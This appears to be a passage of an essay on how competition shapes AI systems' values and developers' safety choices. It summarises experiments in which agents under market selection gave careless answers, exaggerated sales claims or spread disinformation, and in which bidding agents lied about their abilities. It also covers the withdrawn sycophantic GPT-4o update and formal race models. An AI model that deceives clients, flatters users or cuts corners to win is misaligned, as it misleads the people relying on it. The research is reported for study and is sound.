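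A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the probability that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. The commenter argued that distances are so great, and journeys take so many resources, that whoever reaches an area first can protect it with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. On that estimate, leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average, assuming that they take nearly everything if attack has the advantage and almost nothing if it doesn't. The commenter had some doubt, because the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people are about this question, and the estimate deserves little weight because it concerns weapons nobody has built.

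Secure borders would not remove every danger. Another comment suggests that someone with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached. The same comment points out that an early race to launch probes would favour people who don't want to stop and reflect. In the terms of the worked example, reflection is a kind of consumption, and it would put people at a serious disadvantage when decisions are hardest to reverse.

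### Goodness, control and competition

If nobody can make a deal with locusts, the remaining option is to prevent them from arising or growing powerful. That might mean banning the creation of agents with such values, or limiting space colonisation, population growth and military power. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce the limits could become totalitarian, or could end experiment and growth, much as a monopoly keeps out competitors who might do better.

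It is also unclear whether any authority could escape competition. Alexander describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won every competition and is therefore free of bad incentives. Several of his readers objected that real monarchs depend on generals and officials and must constantly compete to keep their support. An AI that ruled the world might have a similar problem, since its parts could compete with each other for influence. A civilisation that suppressed competition at home might also later lose to a more aggressive one from elsewhere, though Carlsmith suspects that no aliens are close enough to matter.

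How much control is worth risking depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it may be less bleak than the name suggests, and he came to regret the name. Locusts would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would have to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure or kindness to the weak.

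Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, despite the dangers of control. The case is strongest for narrow, early measures, because forbidding people to build a particular kind of agent takes much less power than holding down a civilisation of such agents. But a narrow ban works only if people can recognise the dangerous values in advance, and a gradual drift towards valuing power for its own sake would be much harder to recognise than locust-like values.

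### Competition as a source of goodness

Evolution is a competition too, and it produced people who love their children, keep promises and feel sorry for strangers. On one view, this happened because groups and individuals that could cooperate did better than those that couldn't. If so, the moral feelings that Bostrom feared competition would remove came from the same kind of process.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It treats morality as an adaptation to problems of cooperation, and argues that AI systems subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate. It also argues that cooperation becomes more worthwhile as wealth and safety increase, while extra resources bring less and less benefit. Advanced civilisations might then have no reason to colonise whole galaxies, which would help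 explain why we haven't seen any (the Fermi paradox).

The evidence it collects about people is mixed. Young American adults have become more cooperative over 61 years, and in one study wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But when experimenters ask people to divide money with someone else, they tend to offer a smaller share as the sum grows, and in some experiments people lie more readily when lying pays more. These findings all fit the idea that people behave better when doing so means giving up little relative to what they already have. That is encouraging about how rich and secure AI systems would behave, but much less so about AI systems racing for territory.

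A common reply, close to Hendrycks's point about reciprocity, is that competition has produced cooperation mainly among parties of similar power. Humans have also cooperated on an enormous scale to farm animals, which have nothing to bargain with.

People do sometimes sympathize with those who can offer nothing in return. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, and Shulman expected this trend to continue, partly because people like to do good when it takes little sacrifice. But factory farming expanded in rich countries that had such laws, because meat from animals kept in better conditions costs more. Sympathy for the powerless seems to survive competition when acting on it takes almost no resources, as with Shulman's probes, and to lose out when buyers have to pay for it.

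## What markets reward in AI systems: experiments and products

Factory farming spread because its meat was cheaper. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems that compete for buyers gradually change in a similar way. The success or failure of a few commercial products provides rougher evidence from real markets.

### A trait that nobody paid for

The simplest experiment is the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. In every round, all twenty agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers ran ten populations under each payment rule, and ten more under a neutral rule that removed agents at random.

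The two markets started out about equally harsh. Where errors cost 500 units, 63 per cent of answers were wrong, so the average agent earned 100 a round and paid about 315 in fines. Where tokens cost 1 unit each, it earned 100 and paid 309. Either way it would use up its starting balance of 1,000 in about five rounds. The populations then moved in opposite directions:

| Rule | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders (of 20) with descendants at the end |
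|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost 500 | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost 1 each | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

By the last round, the average agent was earning about 70 units a round in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round, so the agents there had not finished adapting.

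Rewording alone seems to make answers longer and more accurate, so a fair test of selection compares each market's last round with the neutral populations' last round. By that comparison, selection explains both changes in the token market. It also explains the gain in accuracy in the market that penalized errors, though that result only just reaches statistical significance. Rewording could explain the longer answers in that market.

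Pilgrim and colleagues use the idea of correlated traits, from evolutionary biology, to explain why accuracy fell in a market that did not reward it. Correlated traits change together because they share a mechanism, so selection on one also changes the other. Here the mechanism was the working the model wrote out, because the researchers had switched off its separate thinking mode. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was nearly as high in the neutral populations, which means the link comes from the model, not the market.

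Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link they already knew about, but others would be harder to foresee. They mention one study in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways, and another in which training on human approval produced flattery at the expense of accuracy.

Each agent kept the same prompt for as long as it lasted, so the mix of prompts changed but no individual agent adapted to the rules. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents alive at the end descended from a single founder out of twenty, which never happened in the neutral runs. The survivors' prompts contained only instructions such as "respond as quickly as possible", with no sign of bad intentions.

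Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks predicted, because the agents kept their costs down and gave useless answers. But this market models customers who never check what they bought.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a more realistic experiment, in which two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of twenty simulated people, played by another language model, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

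Afterwards, the trained model competed with its untrained self, and a separate model checked the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, where a gain of 5 points means winning 55 per cent of contests:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Fault measured | Share of messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% to 1.27% |
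| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% to 5.53% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but most of the faults still became more common, as did populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

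The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The paper's summary reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but that 14 per cent is about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales increase raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, less than the variation between repeated measurements. The largest rise is much harder to dismiss, because false claims in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled.

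Two results in the table also fit poorly with the idea that winning requires deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but gained almost no customers, and Llama's posts won more attention while becoming more accurate. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. A third group trained on pitches picked at random, like the neutral populations of Pilgrim and colleagues, would make it easier to tell how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences and how much from training a model on its own writing.

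The gain in sales carried over to people. When shown pairs of product descriptions, El and Zou's human participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). But the participants only read the descriptions. A real customer who receives a case made of a different material from the one described can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented details in this way.

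Companies that sell AI can also block this kind of training for particular uses. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

### Bidders that overstate their abilities

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits, but the client saw only what the agents claimed. An auditor model checked the claims against the profiles and counted the false ones. After one contest, an agent reviewed what had happened, including its opponent's moves, and revised its instructions.

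Before any revision under competition, and with no instruction to deceive, all six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. Revision made the models lie more often and win far more bids. GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

While revising, GPT-5 must have learned something about persuading the client besides lying more often, perhaps which lies to tell or how to present its real strengths. The researchers also tested GPT-5 with explicit permission to deceive before it had revised anything. Falsehoods appeared in 78 per cent of its turns, as they did for the revised agent, but it won only 8 per cent of contracts. The revised agent won six times as often.

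Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, but this is weak evidence that honest bidders can compete. The auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 per cent of turns, and more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised freely. Strategies aimed at deception also transferred better. Gemini and Qwen used them to win every contract in nine new scenarios, while Qwen won 67 per cent with its honesty-guided strategy.

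The study calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a few agents with a different strategy could not displace. A single revision is too little to establish that, and the researchers did not introduce a few honest agents into a population of liars to see whether they spread. The setting was also unusually favorable to liars. The client chose by claims alone and never saw the work, so a false promise could not damage the bidder's reputation. Ying and colleagues list the lack of long-term reputation among their study's limitations.

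Ying and colleagues also looked for rationalisation. Agents that had revised freely made false claims but recognised all of them when asked. Only agents steered towards deception missed some, with Gemini recognising 67 per cent of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70 per cent. The researchers think these agents had redefined their lies as strategic necessities. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to mislead the client also affected what the agents told the researchers. In either case, competition produced deception in agents that could recognise their claims as false, so a system need not rationalise to follow its incentives.

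### A flattering update and an unpopular replacement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and agreed with users when it should have disagreed. The cause OpenAI later described closely resembles El and Zou's set-up. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signals that had limited flattery. Users who tested the update before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

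Users rated flattering answers highly one at a time, but objected once they noticed the pattern. Their objections prevailed, partly because the flattery was so blatant that people could post examples of it. A milder version might have earned the same ratings without anyone complaining.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users demanded the older model back, some because they had become attached to it, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Many of these users liked the model's warmth. They were not asking for the withdrawn update, and it would be unfair to say that they wanted flattery. But warmth and flattery may well be correlated, so a company that selects for the warmth its customers miss could get more flattery too. The protest also shows that an AI system can become hard to withdraw without aiming to, because the people who depend on it will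 defend it.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Several families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, CBS News reported that month. In court, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At first, this looks like a case of the market punishing a company for causing harm.

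Character.ai's costs alone would have bankrupted it. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even though it had cut staff and replaced its own models with cheaper open ones. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy is weak evidence that markets or courts eliminate harmful products, because a harmless chatbot with the same costs and revenue would also have failed.

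There is also little sign that users punished Character.ai over safety. Its advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in thirteen months (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The pressure over safety came from bereaved families, regulators and state officials. Forty attorneys general intervened in the sale of the company and pointed out that the users of 2.1 million American accounts had said they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

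In December 2026 a buyer won Character.ai's platform, brand and models at a bankruptcy auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the service will continue and that adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. No under-18 accounts will pass to the buyer. If the sale goes through, bankruptcy will have eliminated the company and most of its value, but the characters that users liked will still be available. Excluding minors is a real change, but there is no reason to think customers brought it about.

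### A skill that Moonshot gave up

Before releasing its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

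Weakening its model's hacking ability does not seem to have hurt Moonshot in the market. In early December, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with downloadable weights on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Most customers have no use for a model that can break into computers, so they lose little when it gets worse at this. Removing a skill that many of them pay for would be a harder test. Moonshot would also have had more difficulty if hacking and ordinary programming skills were so closely correlated that it could not reduce one without ruining the other.

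It is less clear why Moonshot made this decision than what it gave up. Concern about misuse, fear of regulators or a wish to reassure business customers could each have led to the same choice. The effect may also fade. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough skill can train the missing material back in, and criminals would have good reason to prefer that version.

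### When careful work pays

The results of Pilgrim and colleagues can be used to work out roughly when a market will favour careful agents over careless ones. Suppose a market charges 1 unit per token and also fines errors. A careful agent, like the average one at the end of the accuracy market, uses 443 tokens and gets 6 per cent of answers wrong. A silent agent, like the average one at the end of the token market, uses 160 tokens and gets 90 per cent wrong. Both receive the same payment per answer, so only their costs matter. If buyers catch a share q of errors and the fine is F, the careful agent does better when

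0.84 × q × F > 283

With a fine of 500, buyers would have to catch about two thirds of all errors for care to be profitable. With a fine of 5,000, they would need to catch only 7 per cent. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest running a mixed market of this kind as a next step, but have not yet done so. Real agents could also settle somewhere between the two types. Still, the calculation shows why the same model can evolve towards care in one market and carelessness in another. It also shows how liability can make up for poor detection if the penalty is large, even when courts catch few cases.

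Fines and damages have a limited effect because a company cannot pay more than it has. An agent in the simulated market with 200 units left loses the same amount whether the fine is 500 or 5,000. Similarly, the prospect of damages gives a start-up that is running out of money little reason to become more careful, although it may matter a great deal to a large company with assets to lose. Rules that apply before harm occurs, such as a requirement to check users' ages, do not depend on the company's ability to pay afterwards.

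The formula leaves out who suffers from the error. In the simulated market, the agent that made the mistake paid the fine. A customer who got a flattering answer from GPT-4o could complain, but readers misled by a false post bought nothing from the company that wrote it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. For such harms, q is close to zero unless a court, a regulator or the company's own staff looks for them.

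### From toy markets to real ones

Small simulations sometimes predict real markets quite well. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence that the same thing happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Nobody has yet produced comparable field evidence that AI agents evolve to be deceptive or careless.

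The results may also depend heavily on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they cite an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could donate to each other over ten generations. Under the same rules, cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those built on GPT-4o. If models can respond so differently to the same market, then the outcome depends on how a company trains its model before selling it, as well as on the payment rule.

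Selection also worked faster in the token market than it does among AI developers. About a tenth of the agents went bankrupt in each round, and the next round began at once with copies of the winners. Developers take months to train a new model, and they look at what went wrong with the last one. The laboratory result probably applies best to the prompts and settings businesses use to deploy AI models, since a company can copy a competitor's approach in an afternoon and drop it a week later. Most businesses already pay by the token, which creates pressure for short answers, and how much accuracy they lose will depend on whether they check the answers.

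Some work is easy to check. A company that buys code can run it to see whether it fails. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage or trust a business partner may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and will have rated the answer long before then.

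## Whether moral constraint is a handicap: what the formal models show

A careful AI developer has to keep up with its rivals as well as please its buyers, and researchers have built formal models of that competition. Most of these models assume that care slows a developer down and brings it nothing in return. A newer model assumes that a constraint can benefit the person who accepts it, because others can see it and rely on it.

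### A race in which care costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

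A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more widely the teams' capabilities vary, so skill matters more compared with risk-taking and a team gains less by dropping precautions.

Take two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/1.5. Winning is worth s, so the team gains sε/1.5. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

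s = 1.5/2 = 0.75

Both teams settle on a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, so neither gains from the risk.

For n teams, the formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1.5, the chance of disaster is:

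| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams usually mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly find that splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to shift from safety to speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

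Lower enmity always helps, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how much can depend on it in a two-country model. A country that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, while a country that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is less than 0.15, racing against a country that has paused makes no sense even if it guarantees victory, because coming second is worth more than 0.85.

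In the table in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. At the lower enmity, however, teams that know everyone's capability are slightly safer than teams that know only their own. This is an exception to the paper's summary, which states that danger increases the more teams know. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks only if its nearest rival is close behind. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

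Armstrong and colleagues do not consider binding promises, but their formulas imply that in the worked example, full precautions are a handicap only if a team cannot prove that it is taking them. Suppose one of the two teams secretly takes every precaution while its rival keeps its safety level at 0.75. The careful team wins only 35 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.35. Now suppose the rival knows that the careful team is taking every precaution and cannot stop. The rival is more likely to win than before, so it has more to lose by causing a disaster, and it does best to raise its own safety level to about 0.90. The careful team then wins 44 per cent of the time, and since its AI never fails, its payoff rises to 0.44. The chance of disaster falls to about 6 per cent.

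### Waiting, luck and risk compensation

Each team in this race makes a single choice, whereas states in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* can hold back a technology until they have learned to use it more safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it will cut corners on safety for a chance at the lead. Helping it catch up would then reduce the danger, so a close race is sometimes safer.

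*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The data did not support the predicted difference between these groups. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and fear of falling behind explained unsafe development better than the level of risk did.

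Whether openness is dangerous depends partly on how much chance affects who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win sometimes. The race is then safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when they are private, unless even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurried to build long-range missiles. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

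Competition can even make firms too slow to release AI systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. A cautious firm is not at a disadvantage if it can learn from other firms' accidents.

Making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger as much as expected. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states that had been avoiding the riskiest technologies may start using them once those technologies become somewhat safer, which can cancel the improvement or even increase the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a similar response among companies. In Gan's scenario, three companies race through the most dangerous stage of AI development, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a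 rule makes each company raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies also move more computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent.

### The size of the safety tax

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a unit of safety always costs a unit of score. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the safety tax vary. A developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. If p is its level of performance and X is the computing power it spends on safety, then

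safety = A × X^α / p^θ

Here A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ determines the size of the tax. Suppose α is 0.5 and a developer doubles its system's performance. To keep the system as safe as before, the developer needs four times as much computing power for safety if θ is 1, twice as much if θ is 0.5, and the same amount if θ is 0. Jensen and colleagues think θ could be low or even negative where customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

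In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. Smaller subsidies also usually help if the developer is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often make disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more worried. This is a problem for the argument that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do, since an investor who accepts it may be backing a company that is only slightly more careful than the others.

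### When a constraint is worth having

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) leaves out the safety tax and examines how a constraint changes other people's behavior. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs and have AI agents act for them. Each person chooses between an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect, and a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. Both are free, and each person can see which one the other has chosen. Moral AI is a commitment device because it visibly removes its user's option to defect.

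Suppose two people each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by defecting. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

Without AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks a stranger will cooperate with probability q expects a payoff of 6q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is worthwhile only if q is at least one half. Since selfish people always defect, everyone defects unless conditional cooperators make up at least half the population.

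Moral AI lowers this threshold. Suppose everyone is defecting, and let x be the share of people who are conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator who adopts moral AI gets 6 from meeting another conditional cooperator, who can see that it is safe to cooperate, and 0 from meeting a selfish person. The average is 6x, compared with 1 from defecting, so moral AI is worth adopting if x is above one sixth. If x is between one sixth and one half, moral AI creates cooperation that would not otherwise exist.

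If x is one third, 60 per cent of conditional cooperators adopt moral AI, which is 20 per cent of the whole population. The other conditional cooperators keep an unconstrained AI, cooperate with anyone who visibly uses moral AI, and defect against everyone else. Mutual cooperation rises from zero to about 9 per cent of meetings, a modest improvement.

The improvement is temporary because selfish people gain the most from it. Leaving satisfaction aside, everyone earned 1 before moral AI was available. Now a selfish person earns 1.8 on average, because one stranger in five cannot retaliate. An unconstrained conditional cooperator earns 1.4, and a user of moral AI still earns 1. Ao and Wu assume that higher-earning types gradually become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from one third towards one sixth, use of moral AI falls to zero, and everyone ends up defecting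 again. Without moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at one third, since both types would have kept earning 1.

As Ao and Wu point out, they reach a conclusion similar to Hendrycks's for nearly the opposite reason. Hendrycks expects constrained agents to lose because they have fewer options. In Ao and Wu's model, people want moral AI because it has fewer options, and it disappears because there are no longer enough people who want it.

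The model does not specify how fast preferences change. The decline could take generations if people acquire their moral preferences mainly from their parents, but a business that loses money by dealing honestly may change its policy within a year.

### Hidden constraints, faulty constraints and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu tested three changes to their assumptions. In one, people can only sometimes see which AI a stranger uses. This reduces cooperation at first and makes moral AI less useful, since people won't cooperate in response to a constraint they can't see. With the payoffs above, if people see each other's choice half the time, moral AI is worth adopting only while conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population. Their decline therefore stops at one third instead of one sixth.

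Another change lets the constraint fail occasionally, so users of moral AI can sometimes defect. Rare failures make moral AI more attractive, because strangers still trust it. If the constraint fails one time in five, people keep using moral AI until conditional cooperators have fallen to one seventh of the population. A slightly unreliable constraint therefore reduces their share more in the long run than a perfect one does. Ao and Wu limit this result to small failure rates, which with these payoffs means less than one in three.

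The most important change lets people see which AI a stranger uses and then refuse to deal with that stranger. If refusing leaves both sides with 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, selfish or not, uses moral AI, refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, and earns 3. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partners and get 0.5. Since selfish people and conditional cooperators earn the same in this equilibrium, selection no longer disfavors conditional cooperators, whatever their share of the population.

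A right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. People might keep accepting every partner, and conditional cooperators would then become rarer, as before. Or the conditional cooperators might all use moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people deal with one another. If conditional cooperators make up between one twelfth and one sixth of the population, selfish people then earn more, because the conditional cooperators find too few partners. Above one sixth, a selfish person would do better to switch to moral AI and join them. Exclusion therefore works only if enough people start refusing at about the same time and keep refusing even when a deal looks tempting.

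### What decides whether constraint loses

These models' results about moral constraint differ mainly because their assumptions differ about how others can respond to it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, rivals cannot respond to a promise, and a careful team's only benefit from its care is a safer AI if it wins. In Ao and Wu's model, strangers respond at once, but they never meet again, so they have no reputation to protect.

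A constraint has to be visible and hard to fake to earn trust. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that requires AI agents to publish a card listing their provider, version and capabilities. The card does not yet certify what an agent will refuse to do. In the basic model, selfish people can pass as cooperators only by giving up the ability to cheat. If they could display the label of a moral AI while using an unconstrained one, people would soon stop trusting the label.

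Repeated dealings can make restraint profitable even for selfish companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can keep to a safe pace only if the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, always racing is also an equilibrium, but at higher levels it is not. Each firm may hold back because it expects the other to do so, and because racing would provoke a race that leaves both worse off. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that never will gets about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing. This small handicap is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

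Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. If firms can develop new models internally for a long time before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly therefore need to know about each other's progress to detect cheating, although Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can also tempt a firm to cut corners when the race is close.

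*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that players will race however large the catastrophe would be. In that model, waiting gives a player no protection against its rival's mistakes, so the shared catastrophe does not affect the choice between moving first and second. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a reason to wait because safety knowledge catches up in the meantime, and because the other firm may wait too. The two models' predictions therefore depend in large part on whether a real pause would produce useful safety research.

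Exclusion protects people who can choose their partners. A business could require its suppliers to use agents that cannot break a contract, and an online marketplace could require the same of its sellers. But refusing to trade with a reckless AI developer does not protect anyone from a disaster the developer causes, so liability matters more for harms of that kind.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much liability could reduce the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. If each also had to count the losses its research could cause its rivals, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures. The scenario also leaves out losses to the public, and a liability rule that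 included them would give companies a stronger reason to slow down. But no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, because insurers would enforce minimum precautions.

The prize for arriving first matters even more in Gan's scenario. If speed did not affect a company's chance of winning the market, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent, even if each company still counted only its own loss. A rule that set one pace for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint value, would lower it to 6 per cent. A company that adopted that pace alone would reduce the risk much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way. If a company slows down only slightly, its rivals might even speed up. In an even race between three companies, this happens if the prize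 is worth less than three times what each company would have without winning it.

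## Whether AI companies keep moral commitments that cost them

In most of the formal models, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, even if that meant slowing down alone. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training its next model because it wanted better safeguards, which is roughly what the promise would have required. This is a good test of whether moral commitments survive competition, because Anthropic stated its principle in advance and then found it increasingly hard to keep.

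### A promise with an exit

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became capable of, say, helping someone make a biological weapon, the rules required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic described the safeguards for the next levels of capability in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined, intending to write them when it knew more.

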